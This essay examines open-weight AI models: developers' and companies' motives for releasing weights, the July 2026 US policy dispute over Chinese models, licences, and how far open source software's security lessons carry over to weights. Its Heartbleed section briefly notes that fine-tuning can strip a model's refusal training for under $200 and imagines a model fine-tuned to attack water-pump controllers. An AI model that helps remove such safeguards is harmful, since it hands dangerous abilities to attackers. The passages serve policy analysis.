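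GLM-5.2 is much closer in capability to the best closed models, so a company with its own servers can use it instead of buying from a closed lab. But it is far too large to run on a dissident's laptop, and it comes without the training data that many scientific questions require. A small model can run on that laptop, and researchers can experiment on it with little compute, but it doesn't reduce the closed labs' power.

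These differences would matter in any compromise. Suppose a government let developers publish only models at least a year behind the best closed ones. Many scientists could accept that. According to Turing Post, Lambert doesn't believe open models will ever catch up with closed ones and thinks this is the wrong way to judge them. Howard could hardly accept the rule, and it would conflict with AI Frontiers' call for "openness by default at the frontier".

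If the government made everyone who downloads a model prove their identity, most scientists would comply, but a dissident would have to put her name on a list. A law requiring developers to publish their training data would give scientists what they need. However, Biderman reports meeting organisations every month that would like to be more open but hold back because copyright law is unclear. Some of them might respond to such a law by releasing nothing, and the dissident would then lose a model she could have used without the training data.

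An advocate who defends releasing a very powerful model on scientific grounds therefore has to show that scientists could not manage with an older or smaller one. A reader commenting on Lambert's essay at Interconnects argues that once Meta's Llama is available, adding a fully open model such as Olmo helps researchers a great deal and bad actors very little. Critics who show that scientists could manage with older models still haven't answered Howard or Gladstein.

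### What developers say about their motives

The people who build open models may have different reasons from the people who argue for them. There seems to be no survey of their motives on the scale of Lakhani and Wolf's study of open source programmers. The closest substitute is Linåker and colleagues' interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The researchers started from 250 popular models on Hugging Face, added community projects they knew of, and recruited developers through email and personal contacts.

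Some of the answers match Lambert's list. AI Singapore, a research programme, regards its models as "public infrastructure" that should stay open so that no single company or country captures the benefits. A lab at Ant Group in China set out to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model and publish the ingredients, because DeepSeek had released only the weights.

Some developers had motives that are not on the list. Several projects wanted models that work well in Thai, Polish or African languages, which large developers had neglected. A developer at the National Library of Norway thought that a publicly funded body should release whatever it legally can. Linåker and colleagues do not report private use beyond a government's reach as a motive, though it is central to Gladstein's case.

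Some developers also cited self-interest. A developer at the Thai company SCB 10X said that if a model stays internal, "no one will know how good your model is". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence found that openness helped it recruit researchers who might otherwise have gone to industry. Lambert gave the Harvard students both principled and self-interested reasons, saying that building open models felt right and served science, and that it was also a way for someone who was not an AI insider to stand out.

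Linåker and colleagues can show from seventeen interviews which motives exist, but not how common they are. They looked for collaborative projects, which probably attract people who value collaboration. They interviewed nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or Alibaba, whose models are among the strongest open ones. They were struck that safety hardly came up. This may partly reflect their prepared questions, which were about collaboration, motives and governance, though a critic could also take it as a sign of naivety.

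*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, about practice instead of motives. It covered 95 programmers who use models from Hugging Face and 50 people who publish them there, about 7% of the 697 publishers invited. Publishers said they left documentation incomplete because of lack of time and technical complexity, and they most wanted tools that make releasing a model easier. Users prioritized better documentation and clearer information about what a model depends on. With so few replies, the publishers surveyed may not represent the rest, but the results suggest that many releases give researchers less to work with than the scientific argument assumes.

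## What do companies and governments gain by releasing weights?

At the largest developers, executives decide whether to release a model's weights, and they have to justify giving away something that can cost billions of dollars to make. Some expect the free model to raise sales of another product. Others want recruits, publicity or the use of other companies' computers. Governments welcome open models because they spread national influence or reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Critics who call open weights a cover for commercial interest are therefore right that companies gain from releasing them. One way to test the charge is to look at what companies did when those gains shrank.

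### How giving away a model can pay

Two products are complements if people use them together and so buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. A company commoditises a complement when it makes a product cheap or free to raise demand for something else it sells. Netscape did something similar in 1998, when it published its browser's code partly to protect its server business. AI models and the chips that run them are also complements.

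Suppose a group of companies has a fixed AI budget of $1 billion a year. Each task costs them $10, with $6 going to the model seller and $4 to the chip seller for computing. The budget buys 100 million tasks, so the model seller receives $600 million and the chip seller $400 million. If the chip seller then publishes an equally good model for free, each task costs $4, the same budget buys 250 million tasks, and the chip seller receives the whole $1 billion.

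Its revenue has risen by $600 million. If half of that is profit, the chip seller can spend up to $300 million a year on free models and still come out ahead. In general:

gain = profit margin × share of the chip market × extra spending on computing − cost of the free model

If the free model costs $200 million a year and the company sells all the chips, it gains 0.5 × 1 × 600 − 200 = $100 million. If it sells only 60% of them, it loses $20 million (0.5 × 0.6 × 600 − 200 = −20), because rival chip makers collect the rest of the new spending without paying for the model. The strategy therefore suits a company that dominates its market.

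It also depends on customers spending what they save:

| Invented case | Tasks | Model fees | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay $6 a task for the model | 100 million | $600 million | $400 million |
| The model is free and customers spend their whole budget | 250 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| The model is free but customers want no more tasks | 100 million | $0 | $400 million |
| The model is free and needs half the computing, and customers double their tasks | 200 million | $0 | $400 million |

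If customers have no use for extra tasks, they keep the savings, and the chip seller has paid for a model that earns it nothing. If the free model also needs less computing, chip sales rise only if customers more than double their use. The model seller loses $600 million in every case, so closed labs have a financial reason to dislike free models.

### Nvidia

Chip stocks fell in July 2026 after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a cheap model close to the best American ones. According to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), investors feared that cheaper, more efficient models would weaken the case for building so many data centres. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thought they had made the same mistake over DeepSeek in 2025. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said, because more people and businesses would use it.

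Nvidia plans to back that belief by spending $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, which also describes the plan as a way to keep developers on Nvidia's hardware. In Nvidia's announcement of the third generation of these models, called Nemotron, a venture capitalist praises them for giving start-ups a head start and helping them "tap into NVIDIA's massive installed base". Spending on this scale is better evidence than an interview that Nvidia expects open models to sell chips, though it doesn't show that the models are good for anyone else.

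Lambert explains in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that Nvidia publishes more than the weights so that many companies can train and run their own models, and all of them will need chips. Having many buyers also makes Nvidia less dependent on its largest customers. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips.

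Huang gives other reasons. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he agreed that somebody has to make open models and said that Nvidia learns a lot about computing by building them. The interviewer suggested that Nvidia sells chips to the leading labs and then widens its customer base by helping everyone else catch up. "No, nothing like that," Huang replied, adding that people who use Nvidia's technology don't have to run it on Nvidia's chips. Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out a sales motive, because as long as Nvidia sells most AI chips, a model that can run on any chip will still mostly run on Nvidia's.

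Huang also isn't attached to openness for its own sake, and closed models need chips too. According to PC Gamer, he told a conference panel that "Proprietary versus open is not a thing", since the industry will have both. He called for everyone to have Anthropic's restricted Mythos model "as a service", which would leave the weights with Anthropic.

Lambert doubts that the plan will pay for itself. Training keeps getting more expensive and complicated, and fewer developers now publish the early versions of their models that outsiders find easiest to build on. Lambert thinks open models will most likely end up doing specialised, repetitive work on companies' private data, while closed labs keep the most valuable markets.

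### Meta

Meta sells advertising, and it needs AI for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", that open models would spread AI's benefits and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for companies that sell access to models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

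By giving Llama away, Meta gained influence over the tools that outside developers used and put pressure on rivals' prices. Lambert says that both Nvidia and Meta commoditise their complements, meaning they make the products that go with their own cheap and widely available. Nvidia wants many other companies to be able to make models, while Meta gives away finished ones, which hurts Anthropic and OpenAI because they depend on selling access to theirs. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta, like Google, can cover the cost with advertising revenue. However, Meta restricted its largest competitors' use of Llama 3.2 by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

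In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", because superintelligence would bring new dangers. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised laboratory, but did not release its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. In July, according to Quartz (2026), Meta began charging businesses for access to a model for the first time. Its prices were about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that openness cost Meta nothing because the company did not sell access to its models, and that reason no longer applied.

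A month later Meta turned back towards openness. It released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to win political support by offering an American alternative to Chinese open models. In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg again warned about concentrated power. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also gave Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

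The large release, Muse Spark Open, came on 15 October with 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company wants "everyone to have access to the best models". But Meta had recently launched a better model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

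Kitson adds a legal motive. The European Union's AI Act exempts truly open source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. The exemption applies more clearly to Glimmer, which Meta published under a standard open source licence, than to Muse Spark Open. The larger model's licence has "limited commercial terms", and a model of that size may well count as a systemic risk.

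### OpenAI

Before OpenAI had anything to sell, its founders were already planning to make it less open. In an email to Elon Musk on 2 January 2016, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

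In the email, whose text Willison (2024) also posted, Sutskever gave a safety reason for becoming less open later. If AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to stop publishing its best models. According to OpenAI's account of its early years, its researchers realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. Investors who provide that much expect something in return, and a company that publishes its best model has less to offer them. By 2023 OpenAI had abandoned its early openness as "just not wise", a phrase that Confino (2023) quotes in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* to contrast OpenAI with Meta.

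OpenAI published Sutskever's email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, to show that its mission had never required it to open its most powerful AI. The company chose evidence that helped its case, but the email does show that the safety argument came first. It also shows that one founder valued early openness partly for recruiting, so anyone who joined in 2016 because of the company's name had reason to feel misled.

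In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, months after DeepSeek's R1 drew attention to China's open models. OpenAI loses few sales by giving away a model weaker than its best ones, and doing so may stop some developers from settling on a Chinese model. In Krywko's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues that American labs risk losing ground if Chinese models are the easiest for the world to adopt.

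### Chinese labs and their government

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because its computers couldn't keep up with demand. American export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. Publishing the weights is a way round the shortage because, in Chan's words, "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. A hosting company in America or Europe that already owns the chips can download K3 and sell access to it, including to people who couldn't get a subscription from Moonshot.

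The hosting company keeps what those users pay unless the licence says otherwise, so Moonshot gains more in reach than in revenue. It can still sell its own subscriptions, and Lambert reports that some makers of open models are trying licences that give them a share of what others earn. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's success showed other Chinese start-ups how much attention an open release can attract from investors and potential staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point about staff in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, arguing that secrecy protects a lead only briefly and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work.

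China's government gains as well. Webster lists several benefits: Chinese technology becomes part of everyday work around the world, people who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may buy Alibaba's cloud services, and free models undercut the high prices of companies in the United States, which restricts China's access to chips.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks some observers misread the speech as committing China to open weights whatever the risks. Xi's next point was that countries should be more aware of risks and ensure "security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese law likewise requires the state to give equal weight to development and security. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 plan, written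 before large language models existed.

Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at any time. Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and that they have not decided what would be. Webster doubts that they fear dissidents with downloaded models, because the best models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars and come with some political censorship trained in. Anyone who used one to organise people online would also have to get past China's identity checks and surveillance. These obstacles are a problem for Gladstein's hope that open weights will protect activists, at least in China. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a likelier reason for a change of policy. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so their future supply depends on whether Beijing keeps allowing companies to release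 them.

### Independence from foreign suppliers

Other governments worry that a foreign government could switch off their software. The American export controls of June 2026 kept Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A foreign ministry that used Fable to translate documents would have had to find a replacement, whereas one with a downloaded model could have carried on. A government can want this protection without believing that openness is good in general.

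Some countries also want to make their own models. In France, Mistral has released Large 4, with a trillion weights, to compete with China's open models. Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States and welcomes Chinese developers' use of Muse Spark Open, just as a Chinese official could welcome Americans' use of Qwen.

Downloaded weights give a government only partial independence. Most governments would still run them on chips designed abroad, and a country that uses Kimi or Muse Spark depends on Moonshot or Meta to release the next version.

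### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and said it would publish the weights by the 27th. Within days, officials in Washington were reportedly discussing a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a serious cyberattack and protect America's lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was checking Chinese models for stolen American technology and could impose sanctions.

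On 24 July Huang posted on the social network X for the first time, to share a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". NVIDIA and its fellow signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying top prices, and that they create competition in chips and services as well as models. The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that open models may turn out safer because more people can test them, as they think happened with open source software. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that broad access might help attackers more.)

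The letter's signatories ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. Providing that computing power would also increase chip sales. None of the signatories promises to release anything, so a company could sign and keep all its best models closed. The letter doesn't mention China, although the models officials were considering banning were Chinese.

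The part of the open letter that most surprised Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was its defence of distillation. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they want narrower laws and contracts to address. They don't explain how to tell the two apart, so a reader could classify it either way if a Chinese lab sent Claude millions of questions in breach of Anthropic's terms. This vagueness probably made it easier for companies with opposite interests to sign. Meta trained Glimmer by distilling its own larger model, and Zuckerberg defends "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest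 AI risk*. OpenAI had been warning Washington against distillation the same week.

The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Dell, the model makers Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and two nonprofits known for open source software, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Reports of who signed differ because the list kept growing. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and the copy of Nvidia's letter on Microsoft's website lists more than 270 as of 3 August. Amazon, SpaceX, Intel and AMD are on it, as are EleutherAI and Lambert's own newsletter, Interconnects. Anthropic is not, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models were at stake. Axios says Huang led the letter, while Willison says Microsoft did.

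Forlini accepts that some of the signatories' concern is genuine, but finds a business interest behind each position. Replit, which sells software tools built on other companies' models, wants cheaper models that it can customise, and its president welcomed the "price pressure" from China. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before its own release in June, so it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Many of the later signatories fit the invented example above. Intel and AMD sell chips, while Amazon and the data-centre company CoreWeave rent out computing. All four gain if customers pay less for models and spend the savings on running them, even though it is Nvidia that pays for Nemotron.

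OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it wants strong open models. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described both companies as warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI said it supported openness within a national framework for testing models, though it didn't explain how that would work. But Sacks's complaint that closed labs want the government to remove their open competitors applies to OpenAI more than its signature suggests. In the same month, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open-weight models a potential dystopia.

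### Did companies stay open when their interests changed?

Meta and OpenAI both keep their best models closed now that publishing them would cost money. A company that believed in openness for its own sake would publish them anyway. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that openness cost Meta little because it didn't sell access to models. Two years later, Meta sells access and has published the weights of its second-best model.

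The timing doesn't prove that money was the cause, because models also became more dangerous over the same years and both companies cited safety. Sutskever's email is good evidence that the concern was real at OpenAI, since it predates the company's products. Meta's motive seems more commercial. It kept the first Muse Spark closed in April, then released the weights of a more capable successor in October, once it had Muse Wonder to sell. A company worried mainly about danger would be unlikely to withhold the weaker model and release the stronger one unless its safeguards had improved. That remains possible, since Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training.

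Nvidia's commitment to openness hasn't been tested, because openness still suits its business. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia will never become a service provider, but he has had no strong reason to break that promise. The Chinese labs' commitment may be tested if they ever get enough chips to serve all their customers themselves.

This is fairly strong evidence that large companies act out of self-interest, but not that every advocate does. EleutherAI signed the same letter as Nvidia, but it had published its models when it had no chips or advertising to sell. A company's self-interest also doesn't make its position wrong. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed with him that open source AI is important. Lane objected that if everyone used Meta's models, only Meta would benefit, and argued that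 open AI therefore needs support from outside such companies.

The closed labs have just as much at stake. Huang says people who warn of AI disasters sometimes do so to raise money or to shape regulation in their own favour, though he sells more chips if their warnings are ignored. Discounting everyone with a stake would exclude almost everyone in the industry, but statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Anthropic would probably gain customers from a ban on Chinese open models, yet Amodei opposed one and called less capable open models "a public good".

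A company's motive helps predict what it will do next. When Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026, developers who had built on Llama were worried, according to *Life After Llama*. Nobody could take away the weights they already had, and Lambert says many companies still run systems built on Llama 3. But developers had no assurance of a successor, and Meta changed course twice between July 2025 and August 2026. Lambert expects open models to depend more and more on Nvidia's money, which will last only while Nvidia thinks free models sell chips.

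## Which lessons of open source software carry over to model weights?

NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter argue that open models may prove safer than closed ones, just as open source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The comparison works only where published weights let people do the things that made open source software secure, and they allow only some of those things. Anyone with the hardware can run a downloaded model privately, test it and train it further. But nobody can read the weights to learn why the model behaves as it does, or use them to rebuild it differently. A fully open model, which is released with its training data and code, removes some of these limits. With either kind of release, the developer can't take back a dangerous ability.

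### Reading

People write source code partly for other people to read. If a payroll program underpays someone, a programmer can find the line that calculates overtime and see the mistake. Moonshot's Kimi K3 consists mainly of 2.8 trillion numbers, and no single one contains the model's rule about overtime. Researchers can learn a good deal from such numbers, as they did with glitch tokens, but they learn it by running experiments.

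In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) points out that programmers write the Linux kernel, while a language model picks up its behaviour in training, often in unpredictable ways. Even the company that trained the model can't read it, so that limit has more to do with language models than with openness.

The company can look at the training data, though, which helps. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) discusses a chatbot's frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in its training text. Outsiders with only the weights can guess at this, but with a fully open model they could count how often the word appears in the training data and in whose writing. Data can also reveal problems that nobody would find in the weights. A later law review article by Nobel and colleagues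 recounts how, in 2023, an investigator found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset widely used to train image generators. Nobody outside the company could have searched a secret dataset for them. But people can know what went into a model without knowing exactly what the model learned from it.

### Modifying and rebuilding

A programmer can change one function in a program and leave the rest alone. Fine-tuning is less precise because it usually changes many weights at once, so the developer has to test afterwards for other changes in the model's behavior. It is still very useful. Nobel and colleagues give the example of training a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals until it writes lyrics in his style.

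Someone who has only a model's weights can't rebuild the model or use a rebuild to check it, as they could with open source software. Turning source code into a working program usually takes minutes or hours on an ordinary computer. If the project supports exact rebuilding and the result matches the file on its website, the user also knows that nobody has added anything to that file. Marcus describes a developer who wants a model for legal reasoning and would like to remove common law from the training text, so that the model doesn't confuse it with statutes. The developer could do this with a fully open model, given enough money for the training run, but not with an open-weight one. Even a model's creators find training hard to repeat reliably, so the retrained model would resemble the original without matching it.

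Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma conclude in the 2024 essay that nobody can truly fork an open-weight model, meaning split off a version and develop it independently. Apple built the core of its operating systems from other people's source code, but they argue that no outsider could have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open source network, include the opposite view, that forking can't require the training code because developers have already made thousands of derivatives of Llama with new capabilities.

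The two sides mean different things by a fork. The makers of those derivatives produced new and useful models, but they couldn't redo Meta's training differently, and when a better Llama came out they had to repeat their own work on it. Programmers who maintain a software fork also fall behind the original, but they can often copy over its later improvements piece by piece. The 2024 essay overstates the limits when it says it is impossible to change a model's architecture, or basic design, with only the weights. A developer can distil an open model into one with a different architecture, though the new model may lose some of the old one's abilities.

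### What is the source of a model?

The GNU General Public License, as quoted by All Things Open, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". This definition is easy to apply to an ordinary program. Nobody edits the compiled file, a long string of machine instructions, if they can edit the text that produced it.

Some people think that a model's source is its training data and the code that processes it. On this view, the weights are like a compiled file. People can run and even alter them, but the developer has kept the source that produced them. The expense of retraining doesn't change this, since a closed program would not become open source if compiling it cost $100,000.

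Others think the weights are the source, because people who want to change a model start from them. A developer who wants a model to be more polite or better at Polish trains the existing weights a little further. Retraining from the data would cost far more and produce a new model, so it is odd to call that the preferred way to modify the old one.

Each side is right about some changes. The developer would use the weights to adjust the model's tone, but would go back to the training data to build the next version or to make sure the model had never learned something. Because an open-weight release doesn't include that data, outsiders can make small changes the way the developer would, but not large ones.

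The OSI's own definition of open source software also relies on the "preferred form", so the organisation had to decide what that meant for AI. It published its answer in late 2024. To count as open source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a system must come with:

- its parameters, such as the weights
- the complete code used to train and run it, including the code that filtered the data
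- information about the training data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system"

The third requirement is a compromise. Developers must share the data they are free to share, and explain where to get any that is public or for sale. If they can't legally share some data, such as patient records, they may describe it instead. A hospital could use the description to assemble similar records from its own patients. The Open Source Initiative argues that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. It also says the volunteers who worked on the definition found the training and processing code more important than the data for changing a system.

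When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, Olmo and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, two later models that people often call open source, would also fail. Nobel and colleagues found that both were released without their training data or training code.

Free software groups were not satisfied with the Open Source AI Definition. According to the OSPO Alliance's slides, the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, would call a system trained on private medical data nonfree, though it accepts that using one could be "ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires public training data, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Other critics called the definition too strict because none of the top commercial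 releases met it. That is a weak objection, since those releases might simply not have been open source. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla praising the definition for asking for more than many supposedly open source models provided.

The objection about private data is harder to answer. A hospital that follows the description using its own patients' records will get a different model, and if the original model has a strange bias, the hospital may be unable to find which training records caused it. The OSI accepts that its definition does not guarantee exact reproduction.

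### Licences

A developer can publish very little about a model and still let people do whatever they like with it. DeepSeek did roughly this with R1, which has a permissive licence. Lambert reports that, as of October 2026, DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, while Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Both licences come from software and let people use, change, sell and pass on the model if they keep the notice. The Linux Foundation has also written a permissive licence, OpenMDW, that covers weights, data and code together.

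Other developers add conditions that no open source licence could contain. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence, whose only addition was that very large commercial products had to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence goes further, with a condition for companies that sell other people access to a model they can control, for example through an API. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in total over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

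The limit counts all of a company's revenue, so a cloud company that earns $25 million a year needs Moonshot's agreement even if only $100,000 of that would come from K3. The licence exempts internal use, so a bank that earns $50 billion can run K3 for its own staff without asking. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

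In effect, Moonshot lets almost everyone use K3 freely except the companies best placed to compete with its own service. On release day, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at the same price as Moonshot. Hosts of a permissively licensed model could undercut its maker without its permission. The matching prices may reflect the agreements, or only the cost of running such a large model.

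The definition of open source software forbids discrimination against particular people or uses. The 2024 essay found that Llama 3.2's restriction on Meta's largest competitors broke this rule, and Moonshot's revenue limit seems to break it too. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently describes K3 as "open weight" rather than open source. Not all developers are becoming more restrictive. Google kept the right to remotely restrict the use of its first three generations of Gemma, then gave it up with Gemma 4.

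It is also unclear how much force these licences have. Lambert says courts have not tested many of the terms, and the OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers weights. That question matters most for copyleft, which depends on copyright. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a developer who wants every modified version to stay open would have to rely on contracts, which generally bind only the people who agreed to them.

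### Many eyes on a model

Raymond claimed that many testers will quickly find almost any problem, and this carries over fairly well to model weights. People with the weights can run as many tests as they can afford, without a company closing their accounts, and can look inside the model. Nobel and colleagues add that outside researchers publish what they find, so other developers can learn from it, while companies with closed models often keep their findings private.

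But testers can only sample what a model does, because people can ask it an unlimited number of things. Suppose a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At ten million requests a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures daily. Three million tests without a failure would lower that limit to ten a day, which is a good argument for having many testers. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real requests, and an attacker will look for unusual requests that nobody tested.

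Raymond's further claim, that the fix will then be obvious to someone, carries over much less well. Someone who finds a bug in a program can often see its cause and suggest a correction, but with an open-weight model they often can't tell what caused a fault, and can only train the model further and test whether the fault has gone. In the 2024 essay, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma therefore thought the safety analogy was weaker for weights. In their 2026 article, they write that the saying about eyeballs "applies with equal force" to AI. That is plausible only when people can see much more than weights. Their own example is a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would need the training data to see whether it included enough people like her, and the car's logs to see whether it detected her.

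### Heartbleed and a dangerous model

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, an open source library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2012 its developers added a feature that let a computer check a connection by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also had to state the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check it. An attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and receive the letter followed by whatever came next in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the website's secret key.

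The faulty OpenSSL code was public for two years before anyone reported it. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful of programmers maintained it, only one of them full-time. In 2014 a Google engineer found the bug while checking the code line by line. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently while working on tools that test programs by sending them unusual messages, a method that would also have worked on a closed program.

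OpenSSL's developers published a corrected version on 7 April 2014, the day the bug became public. The correction was a few lines that made the program ignore any message with a false length. Website owners then had to install the new version and replace any keys that might have leaked. Most large sites acted within days, but many smaller ones never did. In January 2017 Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, still found about 200,000 vulnerable services.

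Now suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and five months later a university team finds that a little extra training lets the model break into the controllers of water pumps. Having the weights helped the team find this, but attackers could have found it the same way. The company has no faulty line of code to correct. It or anyone else with the weights can train the model to refuse such requests, but according to the 2024 essay, a determined attacker can remove this kind of safeguard for less than $200. The company can also train a new model on different data, but that takes far longer.

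Either way, the company then has to get people to switch. If most users reach the model through a few hosting companies, switching could be quicker than it was for Heartbleed. Seven hosts might replace the file within a day. Moonshot could even require large hosts to update promptly in its agreements with them, which it could not do under the MIT licence. A hospital that runs its own copy would probably install the new version eventually, but the attacker would keep the old one.

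Heartbleed endangered the people who ran vulnerable websites, so most of them wanted the fix. If 98% of those websites installed it, about 98% of the problem was gone. But suppose 1,000 organisations have the dangerous model and ten of them want to use it to attack water systems. If the other 990 update, 99% of the copies are safe, but those ten organisations are as dangerous as before.

EternalBlue is a closer parallel to this case than Heartbleed. It was a US National Security Agency tool for breaking into Windows computers, and a group of hackers published a stolen copy in April 2017. Nobody could recall it after that. Microsoft had already corrected the flaw it exploited, but a month later the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed the correction. In the invented case, too, the best defence would be to repair the pump controllers. This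 defence can work against hacking, as long as the flaws are repairable and people repair them. It works less well if the model's dangerous ability is to help someone make a poison, because we can't correct the human body's weaknesses the way we correct software flaws.

So code and weights differ partly in degree. People leave many software fixes uninstalled, and nobody can recall a published attack tool either. Faults that hurt a model's own users, such as wrong advice about drug doses, are much like ordinary bugs, because those users want the corrected version. The letter's comparison is weakest for misuse. When people say that open source made software more secure, they mostly mean that it protected the software's users from attackers. We can learn little from the success of Linux about whether open weights protect everyone else from a model's users.

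A company with a closed model can remove an ability for all its customers at once by changing the model on its own servers. The signatories reply that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They are right, and a stolen model would be as hard to recall as a published one, but a closed model may never be stolen.

### Who takes part and who decides

Intel and AMD write the parts of Linux that support their own chips, then submit their changes to the main project as pull requests. If the maintainers accept the changes, everyone who uses Linux gets them. The 2024 essay argues that this can't work for open-weight models, because nobody can confidently predict how a proposed change to the weights will affect the rest of the model. A company that fine-tunes Kimi for Polish contracts can publish its version, but Moonshot can't simply merge it into the next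 Kimi.

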